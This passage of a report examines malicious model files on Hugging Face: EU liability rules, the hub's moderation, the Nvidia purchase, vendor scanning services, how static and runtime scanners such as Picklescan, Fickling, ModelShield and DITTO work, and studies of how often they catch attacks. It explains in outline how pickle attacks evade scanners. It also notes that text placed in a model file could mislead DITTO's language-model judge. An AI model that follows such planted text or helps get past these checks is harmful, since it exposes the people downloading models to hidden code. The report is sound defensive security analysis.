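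Free and open-source software is outside the Act unless somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who converts models to GGUF for free has no duties under it. The Act sets lighter duties for organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use but don't sell it themselves. They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines. Some "open" models may not qualify for this treatment because their licences restrict how people can use them.

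Under the Act's preamble, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. A hub becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially. The duty that probably matters most for shared models therefore falls on companies that build one into a product. They must take reasonable care that the model doesn't weaken the product's security, even if a volunteer made it. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is less clear how the Act applies to a file that contains only weights.

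The revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was negligent. People can claim for injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data such as family photographs, but companies can't claim for their own losses. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, even with an "as is" clause.

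The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds a free model into a product it sells can be liable if a defect in the model injures a customer. An online platform can be liable in narrower cases, mainly when it leads consumers to believe it is the supplier. Hugging Face shows the publisher's name on every model, which probably keeps it outside that rule for most uploads. The directive is little use against a malicious publisher whom nobody can identify.

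### Openness or prior approval?

Hugging Face argues that no single company can "solve AI" and that progress depends on people sharing their work. The system it prefers for handling risky models, described in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, follows from that view. Users flag models, developers can respond in public, and moderators then consider each case. Hugging Face may make a model less prominent, ask its owner to make it private, or require users to request access. These measures are better suited to models that some people might misuse than to files that steal passwords.

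The practical case against prior approval is stronger. About 6,600 new repositories appear each day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 1,100 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 138 people on eight-hour shifts, not counting changes to older repositories. Ten minutes is also far too short to inspect a large repository properly. Approval would probably favour well-known companies, while students and small laboratories waited.

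OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models, is small enough for its maintainers to review every contribution before accepting it. Siddiq and colleagues counted 16 repositories there. Semgrep still flagged two of them, so human review didn't remove all questionable code.

Critics mostly want the hub to do more than warn. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the hub's warning as "a little tag" next to the file and argues that people who download models have little or no protection. Trail of Bits is a security company that makes its own pickle scanner, but its description of the warning is fair. Siddiq and colleagues want hubs to isolate untrusted code by default, check where files came from and verify uploads more strictly. Digregorio and colleagues ask for clearer labels, which would be the easiest improvement. The hub could label a file in an unsupported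 format "Not scanned" instead of "Safe".

Hugging Face may also apply its rules inconsistently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October the company removed a model advertised for offensive cyberattacks but left up similar ones, including others from the same account, and didn't answer questions about the difference. Such models mainly endanger people other than those who download them. Some cases are also hard to judge, because removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove criminal intent. But if the company can't explain how it applies a written rule, users have less reason to assume that it enforces its malware rule evenly.

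Hugging Face could do much more without approving every model in advance. It could hold new files until the scans finish, which would usually delay publishers by a few minutes. It could also refuse to deliver an "Unsafe" file, whether through the website or an automated download, unless the user explicitly asked for it. Some harmless models would get caught, including Keras models with custom layers, so publishers would need a quick way to appeal. Both changes would make the existing scans more useful, though neither would have stopped November's GGUF attacks, which nobody had noticed before Düzgün's scan.

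### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would remain open to models from every developer and that users could choose their own software, cloud services and hardware, without needing Nvidia's chips.

The announcement has much less on security. Huang lists "safety", reliability and model evaluation among the things Nvidia's engineering could help improve, and argues that open models in general can strengthen cybersecurity. The announcement contains no commitment on malware scanning, scan labels, takedowns or warnings to past downloaders. Nvidia has the money and expertise to improve all of these.

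The purchase would also give the hub's owner an interest in how the hub labels models. Nvidia describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models. Some of its popular repositories have contained pickle files, so a stricter policy on pickle would affect its releases. If Hugging Face kept showing each scanner's result separately, the results from outside scanners would help users see whether the hub treated Nvidia's models like everyone else's.

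## How vendor scanning services work and what they sell

The badges from outside scanning services on Hugging Face look much alike, but one service takes files apart to look for harmful code, while another only checks whether anyone has already analysed the same file. Anyone can read the results for free, and most of the companies make their money from related products.

### The outside services on Hugging Face

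In October 2024, the machine-learning security company Protect AI (2024) announced that its Guardian scanner would examine every model on the hub. In *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI*, mcpotato and sean-pai warned that there was a backlog of over a million models at the time.

The security company Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI, the maker of Guardian, on 22 July 2025 and is building the technology into a paid product called Prisma AIRS, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025). Hugging Face still lists Guardian under Protect AI's name, so users may not realise that Palo Alto Networks now supplies it.

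JFrog (2025), which sells tools for storing and distributing software, announced its partnership on 4 March 2025. It planned to mark safer models with a "JFrog Certified" checkmark in its scan results. "Certified" is a strong word for the result of an automated scan. Many of the people Digregorio and colleagues surveyed stopped worrying about a Keras file because of a setting named `safe_mode`, and the checkmark could easily have the same effect.

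VirusTotal, a service that collects malware reports, partnered with Hugging Face in October 2025. When someone opens a file's page, the hub compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with VirusTotal's records, without sending the file itself. If VirusTotal has analysed an identical file before, the page shows the result. The partnership post, *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025), describes all 2.2 million public repositories as "continuously scanned", which overstates what these lookups do.

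Changing a single byte gives a file a different hash, so VirusTotal will usually have no record of a new malicious model. The lookup works better for known malware that people upload again. Unlike a scan at upload, it can also flag a file months later, even if the repository hasn't changed.

VirusTotal (2025) is also adding specialised tools for model files, including Picklescan and ModelScan. Since Hugging Face already runs Picklescan itself, two of the badges beside a file may eventually show results from the same program.

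Cisco, which develops the ClamAV antivirus program, also partners with Hugging Face. It has extended ClamAV to detect risky code in common model files, including pickle files. The hub's page on pickle scanning therefore seems out of date, since it describes ClamAV as not covering pickle attacks.

None of these companies' announcements gives a price, a length for the agreement or a guaranteed rate of detection.

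### Three free scanners

Anyone can also scan a model on their own computer. The three best-known free tools differ in which files they read and how they identify dangerous content.

| Tool | Made by | Files it reads | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Matthieu Maitre | Pickle, including PyTorch archives | Lists of dangerous and safe imports |
| ModelScan | Protect AI | Pickle, Keras and TensorFlow | Known signs of unsafe code |
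| Fickling | Trail of Bits | Pickle, including PyTorch archives | An allowlist for machine-learning files, and a separate general check |

Picklescan and ModelScan report what they find and leave the decision to the user. Fickling can also check every import as a pickle file loads and stop the load if an import isn't on its allowlist. A developer turns this on by adding one line at the start of a program. The check resembles PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, but it also covers other libraries that use pickle.

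### A static scan, step by step

All three tools use static analysis, meaning they inspect a file without running it. Suppose a small laboratory has trained a model to recognise birdsong and uploaded it as `pytorch_model.bin`. A scan of that file goes roughly as follows.

1. The scanner identifies the file type. JFrog's scanner uses both the file's extension and its opening bytes, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*.
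2. It unpacks the file and finds `data.pkl` inside. Archives can contain further archives, which Guardian also opens.
3. It reads the pickle instructions in order and lists every function and class that the file would import.
4. It compares that list with a denylist, an allowlist or both.
5. Some scanners then examine how the file uses each import, including the inputs it passes to a function and what it does with the result.
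6. The scanner gives any problem a category and a severity.

Python comes with a tool for the third step, which translates a pickle file's instructions into readable form. Picklescan needs only the names of the imports, which it then checks against its lists. Fickling also works out what the instructions would do and writes the result as ordinary Python for a person to read. It follows the instructions symbolically, recording each function call without making it.

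The last step varies a lot between tools. ModelScan assigns one of four severity levels, from low to critical. Protect AI gives each type of threat a code, such as PAIT-TF-200 for a hidden backdoor in the structure of a TensorFlow model. Fickling includes reasons with its verdict. Its sample report rates a call to `eval`, which runs text as Python, as overtly malicious, and notes that the file never uses the result. That is suspicious because a file meant only to rebuild a model has little reason to calculate something and throw it away.

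### Running two import lists through a denylist and an allowlist

The birdsong model needs three imports. Two are standard in PyTorch files, and the third is a class the laboratory wrote. An attacker's version of the file keeps the two standard imports and adds `eval`.

| Import | In the harmless file | In the attacker's file | On the denylist | On the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `collections.OrderedDict` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
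| `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `birdlab.layers.SongEncoder` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `builtins.eval` | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A scanner with a denylist correctly passes the harmless file and flags the attacker's. A scanner with an allowlist flags both files. It flags the harmless one because the list's author didn't know about `SongEncoder` and so didn't include it.

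The allowlist does better if the attacker replaces `eval` with a little-known function that can also run commands. That function won't be on either list, so the denylist passes the file and the allowlist flags it. But the warning will look like the one for `SongEncoder`, and a user who has dismissed several such warnings may dismiss this one too.

Picklescan labels an import "dangerous" if it is on the denylist and "suspicious" if it is on neither the denylist nor the allowlist. The "suspicious" label accurately reflects the scanner's uncertainty, but many users will probably ignore it. In a March blog post, JFrog (2025) counted over 28,000 models on Hugging Face labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month.

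### Which kind of list is better?

Trail of Bits argues for allowlists because a complete denylist would have to cover every dangerous function in almost every Python library. To demonstrate the problem, its engineers uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners there didn't detect it.

Trail of Bits built Fickling's allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular repositories. Most of the files used the same few imports. The list includes an import only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of other objects, fetch further Python objects, or start loading another file. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

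The perfect score is limited evidence because the engineers made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones, and an allowlist catches any inserted import that isn't on it. The 99% figure is more useful, but the clean files also came from public Hugging Face repositories, and the post doesn't mention keeping them separate from the files used to build the list. A laboratory with unusual models would probably see a false-alarm rate above 1%.

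JFrog prefers a denylist that a research team keeps up to date. It argues in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) that a strict allowlist slows developers down and encourages them to switch the protection off. Flair's maintainers did switch off PyTorch's allowlist for their users, which gives this worry some support.

The better choice probably depends on who has to deal with the alarms. A bank that uses ten models can have someone check each unfamiliar import once and add it to an allowlist. That would be impractical for a hub with 3 million models, where an allowlist would produce many warnings about harmless research code. Hugging Face's documentation includes a proposal for an allowlist with wildcards that would permit a whole library at once. This would reduce false alarms but also let through any dangerous function in a permitted library.

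### What a function's inputs can reveal

Both kinds of list classify functions by name, but some functions are harmless in one file and dangerous in another. The most common example is `getattr`. Image-recognition models in the YOLO family use it to fetch their own `forward` function, which runs the model. An attacker could use it to fetch a function that runs system commands. In both cases, the import list includes `getattr` but not the function it fetches.

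JFrog's scanner tries to tell harmless uses of `getattr` from dangerous ones. It extracts any code in the model, turns compiled code back into readable Python, and converts the result into a standard form. It then checks what `getattr` fetches and drops the warning if the use is harmless. The method is also useful for the compiled Python in Keras's Lambda layers. According to JFrog, other scanners marked any model with such a layer as suspicious without examining the code inside.

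Deeper analysis can also find attacks that a list would miss. JFrog describes a model on Hugging Face that scanners had labelled safe. When a user loaded it, it downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model. The first file contained no harmful code, and it downloaded the second model with a function from Hugging Face's own transformers library.

This example also shows a limit of static analysis. A scanner can detect that the first file fetches something from the internet, but the owner of the second model can replace that model after the scan. The only safe verdict is therefore that the first file shouldn't fetch models at all.

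Analyzing the code properly takes more work than matching names and leaves more room for error. *SafePickle* (2026), which proposes a scanner based on machine learning, notes that most existing tools still check only imports, so several scanners can easily make the same mistake.

### Why static scans make mistakes

The simplest reason a scanner misses a malicious model is that it can't read the file. JFrog's documentation lists nine types of model that its scanner supports, including pickle, PyTorch, NumPy and GGUF, but not ONNX, Skops or the newer `.keras` format. Even in supported formats, the scanner looks only for certain dangers. JFrog checks GGUF files for code that could run when the model is used, but Fogel and colleagues' malicious templates relied on plain English instead.

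A good scanner reports clearly when it couldn't scan a model. Protect AI's *ModelScan* returns one code for "no vulnerabilities found", another for a failed scan and a third if it received no supported files. Picklescan also has a separate code for failure, according to *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, its page on Python's package site. If a company's system blocks a model only when the scanner reports malware, models that couldn't be scanned will still get through. JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails, which is inconvenient but sensible.

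Incomplete lists are a more lasting problem. Hugging Face doesn't check Python packages for dangerous functions, and new versions of those packages keep adding functions that nobody has assessed. Specialists miss things too. GitLab's *GHSA-r48f-3986-4f9c* (2026) describes two bugs in Fickling's general check, which is separate from the allowlist guard. Together, the bugs, one of them an incomplete denylist, let a malicious file pass as "likely safe".

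A scanner can also fail, even with a perfect list, if it reads the file differently from the program that loads it. For example, a damaged archive may stop the scan but still load in PyTorch, so the scanner doesn't check what the user's machine will run. JFrog found three serious flaws in Picklescan in 2025, two of them of this general kind. It reported them on 29 June, and the maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September.

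These differences are hard to eliminate because PyTorch's developers want to load as many old and slightly broken files as possible. Each time they make the loader more tolerant, every scanner's developers have to do the same. A loader that checks imports itself, as Fickling's guard and `weights_only` do, largely avoids the problem because it reads the file only once.

### What the companies sell

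Besides the scan results on Hugging Face, Protect AI publishes fuller reports on Insights DB, a free public site, and JFrog has a free site that explains the types of threat it looks for. The companies charge for acting on the results automatically.

| Company | What a paying customer can do |
|---|---|
| Protect AI, now part of Palo Alto Networks | Set rules for which models staff may use, and block those that fail |
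| JFrog | Block downloads of high-risk models, and see the decompiled code behind a verdict |
| Cisco | Block models because of threats, their licences or the region they come from |

Protect AI argues for a paid gateway by quoting documentation in which Hugging Face tells users that it is "your responsibility as a user to check if something is safe". The company says a large business can't leave this to individual employees. Protect AI is making a sales pitch, but its argument is reasonable because automated downloads bypass the labels.

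JFrog makes a similar pitch in its account of the model that fetched a second, malicious one. The company writes that its scanner would have caught the first model and that its paid product, Curation, would have blocked the download of the second. Someone who relied only on the free label would have had the scanner's protection but not Curation's.

Companies may also pay for scanning to check private models they have bought or trained themselves, since Guardian's free service covers public repositories. However, Palo Alto Networks' paid service can't scan a private Hugging Face repository directly. The customer has to download the files and scan them locally, according to the vendor's *Scan a Hugging Face Model*.

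Customers can also weaken a paid scan by setting it up carelessly. The Palo Alto Networks tool scans the latest version of a model unless the user specifies another, so the result may not apply to the version a company's servers are running. It also lets users leave out files. One example in the documentation scans only `.bin` and `.json` files, which saves time with a large repository but would skip any custom Python code.

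The free badges are good advertising. Every visitor to a model's page sees the vendor's name, and because the label warns without blocking, it also promotes the blocking that vendors charge extra for. Hugging Face's users get scans they would otherwise have to run themselves. The vendors' commercial interest gives them a reason to publish large, alarming numbers, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

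### What the terms promise

The free tools come without a warranty, as is standard for free software. Protect AI distributes ModelScan under the Apache License, and Fickling is under the LGPL; both licences disclaim warranties. If ModelScan fails to flag a malicious file, the user has no claim under its licence.

Some scanning tools have warned users that a file can pass a scan and still be unsafe, but a "No issue" badge on a web page gives no such warning. When an early version of Fickling from Trail of Bits (2021) found nothing wrong, it printed a warning that the file "may still be unsafe" and that users should not load it if it came from an untrusted source.

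In a legal notice at the end of its press release on the partnership, JFrog warns investors that the expected improvements in safety and users' trust are not certain. Companies listed on a stock exchange routinely add such notices, so this one is weak evidence of how confident JFrog is in its scanner. But the release contains no promise to users about how accurate the scanner is.

A paying customer's rights depend on its contract. If a missed attack would be expensive, the business should check the contract, rather than the vendor's marketing pages, for any promise about detection and for the limit on damages.

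### Protect AI's 352,000 issues

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Because the count includes issues that were only suspicious, it does not show that Hugging Face had tens of thousands of malicious models.

The 4.47 million versions came from 1.41 million repositories, about three each, so the "4M models" in the title includes many models more than once. The 51,700 models with issues are about 3.7% of the repositories and average nearly seven issues each. The post doesn't define an issue, so the same call repeated in several files or versions may count as several issues.

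More importantly, the total includes models that contain code but aren't malicious. Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something innocent. This policy is defensible for a bank, which may not want any model that runs unexpected code. The three-month search that Digregorio and colleagues cite found only 91 malicious models, so most of the 51,700 are probably harmless.

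Protect AI's public threat categories don't help much in distinguishing malicious code from suspicious code. *PAIT PKL 100* covers malicious code in a pickle file and *PAIT PKL 101* covers suspicious code, but their lists of key points are almost identical, with "suspicious" in place of "malicious". A breakdown of the 352,000 issues by category would still have been useful, but the post doesn't include one.

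The count depends heavily on what the scanner looks for. In January 2024, Protect AI reported that over 3,300 of 400,000 models, about 0.8%, could run "rogue code". By the time it reported 3.7% 15 months later, it had moved from ModelScan to Guardian, which reads more formats and detects more types of problem. The later figure also explicitly includes suspicious cases. Because of these differences, the rise doesn't show that the hub became four times as dangerous.

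The company also reports answering 226 million requests from Hugging Face in 30 days, with a response time of 7.94 milliseconds. No scanner could read a model of several gigabytes that quickly. Most of the requests were probably for results Guardian had already stored, so the count measures traffic on the hub rather than the amount of scanning.

### JFrog's 96%

JFrog has published two versions of its best-known figure, with different meanings. In its blog post, the company reports that over 96% of the models marked "Unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false positives. In its press release, it says its scanner "eliminates more than 96% of false positives" from other scanners.

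Suppose Hugging Face had marked 1,000 models as unsafe. Under the first version of the claim, 960 of them would be harmless and 40 dangerous. Under the second, JFrog's scanner would clear 96% of the 960 harmless models, or about 922, leaving 38 harmless models and the 40 dangerous ones, so nearly half of the models still flagged would be harmless.

JFrog itself decided which alarms were false. The blog post mentions no outside reviewers and gives neither the number of models nor a list that others could check. Wrongly clearing dangerous models would have made JFrog's figure look better. If its analysts had wrongly cleared 20 of the 40 dangerous models in the example, they would have counted 980 false positives and reported 98%.

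The basic finding is still believable, because malicious models are rare and `getattr` is common in harmless ones. But the figure covers only models that other scanners had already marked "Unsafe", so it doesn't measure how many attacks JFrog's own scanner misses.

Based on its own evaluation, JFrog also reported 25 malicious models that no other scanner on Hugging Face had identified. One example of a malicious model in its blog post opens the Windows calculator, which security researchers often do to prove that they can run a command without causing damage. JFrog is right that a scanner should flag such a file, since an attacker could substitute any other command. But a count that includes demonstrations overstates how many criminals are uploading models.

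The same uncertainty affected JFrog's earlier research, which flagged about 100 worrying models in 2024. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* points out that some of them may have come from other security researchers.

Protect AI and JFrog can disagree about a file even when both scanners work correctly. Protect AI's policy treats a harmless Keras model with a Lambda layer as a risk, while JFrog's treats flagging it as a false alarm. JFrog warns in its documentation that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog doesn't, and vice versa. Users who see two different badges would benefit from checking what kind of code the file contains before deciding which one to believe.

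### Attacks and flaws the vendors have found

Security companies have found many of the real attacks on people who download models. JFrog reported November's credential stealers, HiddenLayer reported the fake OpenAI repository, and Pluto Security and Zafran reported the flaws in Hugging Face's own libraries. Few users would have the time or skill to do this work, and a company with no products to sell would have little reason to pay for it.

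Protect AI also pays outsiders to look for flaws. Its bounty programme, huntr, had over 17,000 researchers in 2025. The programme began accepting reports about flaws in model files in October 2024 and had received more than 200 by the following April. One report was about a serious flaw in Keras, CVE-2025-1550, that let a model run code despite the library's protections. Guardian was warning Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public. Protect AI adds findings from these reports to its scans on the hub, so people who have never paid the company also benefit.

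The vendors have also improved tools that compete with their own. After finding the flaws in Picklescan, JFrog worked with the tool's maintainer to fix them and waited until three months after the fixes were released to publish the details. JFrog recommends its paid products several times in the article, but the repaired Picklescan is free.

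## How common malicious models are and how well scanners find them

Scanning vendors' counts of malicious models include harmless ones that contain unusual code. Two research groups have searched Hugging Face and tried to tell the two kinds apart. Their results suggest that at least one model in every few thousand is malicious. But most of the malicious models found recently look like tests by people who study scanners, and hardly anyone downloaded them.

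### Two searches of Hugging Face

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a tool that extracts code from model files and traces where data goes, so it can detect, for instance, code that sends details of the user's computer over the internet. The researchers ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. By July 2024 they had covered 705,991 models and identified 91 as malicious, or about one in 7,800. Publishers had uploaded the 91 between March 2022 and June 2024.

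In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) looked only at new uploads. Their tool, ModelShield, runs each model and monitors its behavior. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, they confirmed 41 as malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope, where the same rate would have produced about 12, or among 10,000 on Kaggle, where it would have produced about four.

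The newer rate is three times as high, but the two studies counted differently, so the risk on Hugging Face didn't necessarily triple. MalHug examined what was left on the hub after owners and moderators had deleted some of the bad models. ModelShield caught its 41 within 23 days of upload, and 12 of them were gone from the hub by September. MalHug's total also includes 133,058 repositories with no model in them, and leaving these out raises its rate to one in 6,300.

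A few accounts can also change the rate a lot. Four accounts uploaded 22 of the 41 models, and without those 22 the 2026 rate would have been less than half as high. The wider range of formats ModelShield reads probably explains little of the difference, since nearly everything it found was a pickle file of some kind. The exceptions were four files in the NumPy format, which Zhao and colleagues had classed as secure.

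Both rates are lower bounds. MalHug couldn't examine about 55,000 models with restricted access, and it checked for a fixed set of risky functions. ModelShield only detects harm that occurs during monitoring. To see what ModelShield had missed, Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected everything that any of them flagged. They confirmed eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had found. If it missed the same share elsewhere, the 105,000 uploads contained about 66 malicious models, or one in 1,600. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the estimate excludes any malicious models that all five tools missed.

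Neither project looked for malicious chat templates, so neither would have counted the five GGUF models that Düzgün found among 3,273,389 repositories in November.

### Most of the finds look like tests

Of the 41 models, 24 have "bypass" in their names, and another nine have "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution). Criminals don't usually give malicious files such revealing names, so the uploaders were more likely testing scanners. Some may have hoped for a reward from a programme such as Protect AI's huntr.

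Calling these models malicious is still reasonable, because anyone who loaded one would have run a stranger's commands. A label isn't enough to establish the uploader's intentions either. Zhao and colleagues found that one account had uploaded ten models marked "for research use", with warnings not to download them, but the models' code gave outsiders control of the user's machine through servers in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland.

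Ali and Case describe two of their 41 finds as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of Qwen2, Alibaba's language model, and would have let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it. A user could have noticed the problem from the size of the weights file, which was 10 kilobytes instead of the about 300 megabytes the described model should have needed. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the researchers' report.

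The other posed as a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts an existing model. It collected account details and environment variables and sent them to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it, but the hub was still hosting it in September.

By 19 August, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which they describe as real-world malware. That brings the total to four real-world malware models in about 329,000, or one in 82,000. This figure is also a minimum, and it depends on the researchers' judgement of what an attacker intended.

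Few people were exposed to the 41 models. ModelShield recorded 424 downloads in total, and 35 of the models had none. One of the models found later had 126 downloads within an hour of upload, many of them probably automatic, so even these numbers may overstate the danger to people.

Popular models seem much safer than new uploads as a whole. Of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular new repositories, Hugging Face had labelled 21 "unsafe". The researchers read the instructions in all 21 and found nothing malicious. Another 685 files had no valid scan result, and they turned out to be harmless too. The researchers didn't read the thousands of files labelled "safe" or "caution", so those could still include an attack that the scanners missed.

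### How ModelShield watches a model run

Static scanners infer what a file would do without running it. Runtime analysis runs the model in isolation and records its behaviour, but it is hard to tell which behaviour comes from the model. One call to PyTorch's loading function can cause thousands of requests to the operating system, nearly all of them routine. An earlier runtime tool recorded suspicious requests without identifying their source, and Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged were harmless.

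ModelShield deals with this by labelling each request with the step that caused it.

1. It works out the model's format from the settings, the file name and the first few bytes, and picks one of five prepared Python environments.
2. It puts a wrapper around the library's loading function. When the function starts, the wrapper attaches a tag that identifies the model and the current phase, either loading or running.
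3. It loads the model in a separate process with limits on time and memory. It then makes up a suitable input, such as a random image, and runs the model on it.
4. A monitor in the core of the Linux operating system records each request to open a file, start a program or contact a server, together with its tag. If the model starts another program, that program inherits the tag.
5. ModelShield compares the tagged requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as credential theft, cryptocurrency mining and encrypting the user's files.

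One pattern of credential theft is to open a private key file, read it, connect to an outside server and send data. ModelShield looks for those events in that order and checks that they are related. Ordinary software often reads a system file and then contacts a server for an unrelated reason, so a tool that checked only the order would flag it.

Ali and Case also gave GPT-5.5 the records of 10,000 models that had passed and asked it to look for anything the patterns didn't cover. It found one more malicious model, which is included in the 41 and led to the 195th pattern. It also raised false alarms, in one case flagging an ordinary check for a folder as evidence of hidden code.

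ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds to scan a model, not counting the download, and finishes 90% of models within 35.5 seconds. Picklescan's median is 0.07 seconds and ModelScan's is 2.33. One copy of ModelShield can scan about 4,856 models a day, so two copies could keep up with the 6,600 repositories that appear on Hugging Face daily. A hundred copies could scan the existing 3.3 million in about a week. These figures are optimistic because the researchers skipped files over 5 gigabytes and used machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, which can't hold a large language model.

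### The 336-file test and ModelShield's 37 misses

Ali and Case tested ModelShield on the files that Kellas and colleagues had collected to test PickleBall. To find harmless models, Kellas and colleagues reviewed the 400 most popular pickle models whose documentation pointed to a loading library. They settled on 16 libraries and gathered 252 models with at least 100 downloads a month. Of the 84 malicious files in the set, two earlier scanning projects, one of them MalHug, had found 82 on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners.

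ModelShield flagged none of the harmless models, but it also missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones.

| Why ModelShield didn't flag the file | Files |
|---|---|
| The file ran but did nothing that ModelShield counts as harmful | 23 |
| A Python package that the attack needed was missing | 5 |
| The attack was written for Windows | 4 |
| The attack was broken or needed a file that wasn't there | 4 |
| The file was harmless, and the test set had mislabelled it | 1 |

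Of the 23 files that did nothing harmful, 16 only printed a message and four wrote a file somewhere unimportant. ModelShield found the five attacks that had missing packages after the researchers installed those packages, which raised its total from 47 to 52.

Ali and Case say that none of the 37 was a classification error, because ModelShield flagged every harmful pattern it observed. That is a fair defence of the pattern matching, but it doesn't help a Windows user who loads one of the four Windows attacks. An attack triggered by a certain date or input would also do nothing during a 12-second test. Even the files that only print a message show that the uploader can run code on the user's machine, and the next version could do something worse.

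Qin and colleagues ran the mislabelled file in isolation and agreed that it was harmless, so PickleBall's perfect score of 84 blocked attacks includes one harmless model.

### How the other scanners did

The table compares the tools on the PickleBall files and on ModelShield's 41 finds. ModelAudit is another static scanner. DynaHug is a runtime tool that learns what normal models do and flags anything unusual.

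| Tool | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | ModelShield's finds detected (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 (29%) |
| Picklescan | 79 | 16 | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 (93%) |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | Could analyse only 5 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

Ali and Case compiled the list of 41 from ModelShield's own finds, so its score of 41 out of 41 doesn't measure how well it detects attacks. The other scanners' percentages cover only attacks that ModelShield detected, and leave out the three that static scanners found and it missed. These percentages are probably also lower than the scanners would achieve against ordinary criminals. Several of the 41 have "modelscan" in their names, so it isn't surprising that ModelScan missed most of them.

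The 84 older files are biased in the other direction. Scanners had already found nearly all of them, so the set contains few attacks that are hard to detect. Picklescan detected 94% of the old files but only 56% of the new ones, which shows how much a scanner's measured detection rate depends on who wrote the attacks.

Ali and Case also ran 25 published variants of pickle attacks, most of them disguised. ModelScan caught 9, Picklescan 14, Fickling 18, ModelAudit 19 and ModelShield all 25. The test suited ModelShield because every sample tried to read a private key, which its monitor could observe.

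Hugging Face's own malware scanner had flagged six of the 41 models and some of the files in a seventh. Picklescan, which the hub runs, caught 23 when Ali and Case ran it themselves. Hugging Face's count may be lower because it leaves out some of the hub's checks, or because the hub treats weak warnings differently.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If a tool makes no mistakes in *n* trials, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 252 models that is 1.2%, or up to about 1,250 false alarms in 105,000 models. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelTracer, an older runtime tool, it also flagged none of the 252, and it caught 44 of the malicious files, only three fewer than ModelShield.

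### Different tests of the same scanner

Qin and colleagues compared three of the static scanners on 1,051 pickle files, including the 336 from the PickleBall set. Some of their results look very different.

Fickling flagged only 2 of 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's test, but it flagged 98.8% of the malicious files it could read in Qin and colleagues' test. Most of those readable files were also in Ali and Case's test. Ali and Case say that Fickling couldn't parse PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions, so the two teams probably ran it or counted its failures differently.

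Both teams found that Fickling flagged nearly every harmless model, but its maker, Trail of Bits, reported that the tool passed 99% of clean files. Trail of Bits tested Fickling's allowlist for machine-learning files. Qin and colleagues describe a much shorter default list that permits only a few of Python's built-in types, so they seem to have tested Fickling's general check. A company that installs Fickling could get either result, depending on which check it uses.

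Picklescan flagged 6% of the harmless files in Ali and Case's test and 29% in Qin and colleagues'. The rates probably differ because Qin and colleagues counted a warning about an unknown import as an alarm, while Ali and Case counted only imports known to be dangerous. Both choices are defensible, but either percentage will mislead a user who doesn't know which warnings it includes.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tries to reduce false alarms by looking at how a file uses each import. It opens the file with the same loading function the user would, but records the risky pickle instructions instead of carrying them out. It then removes the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the remaining steps look like part of rebuilding a model. For example, DITTO passed a YOLO model that all three older scanners had flagged for a harmless use of `getattr`.

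DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in the test and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless ones, taking 4.2 seconds per file. Its accuracy depends on the language model it uses as a judge. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 attacks, which the researchers describe as obvious demonstrations, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. Qin and colleagues assembled the test files themselves, so DITTO might do less well in an independent test. An attacker could also put text in a model file to mislead the judge. DITTO still recognised the attack in the one such case they describe, but they don't rule out that a cleverer message would work.

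### Uploading test files to Hugging Face

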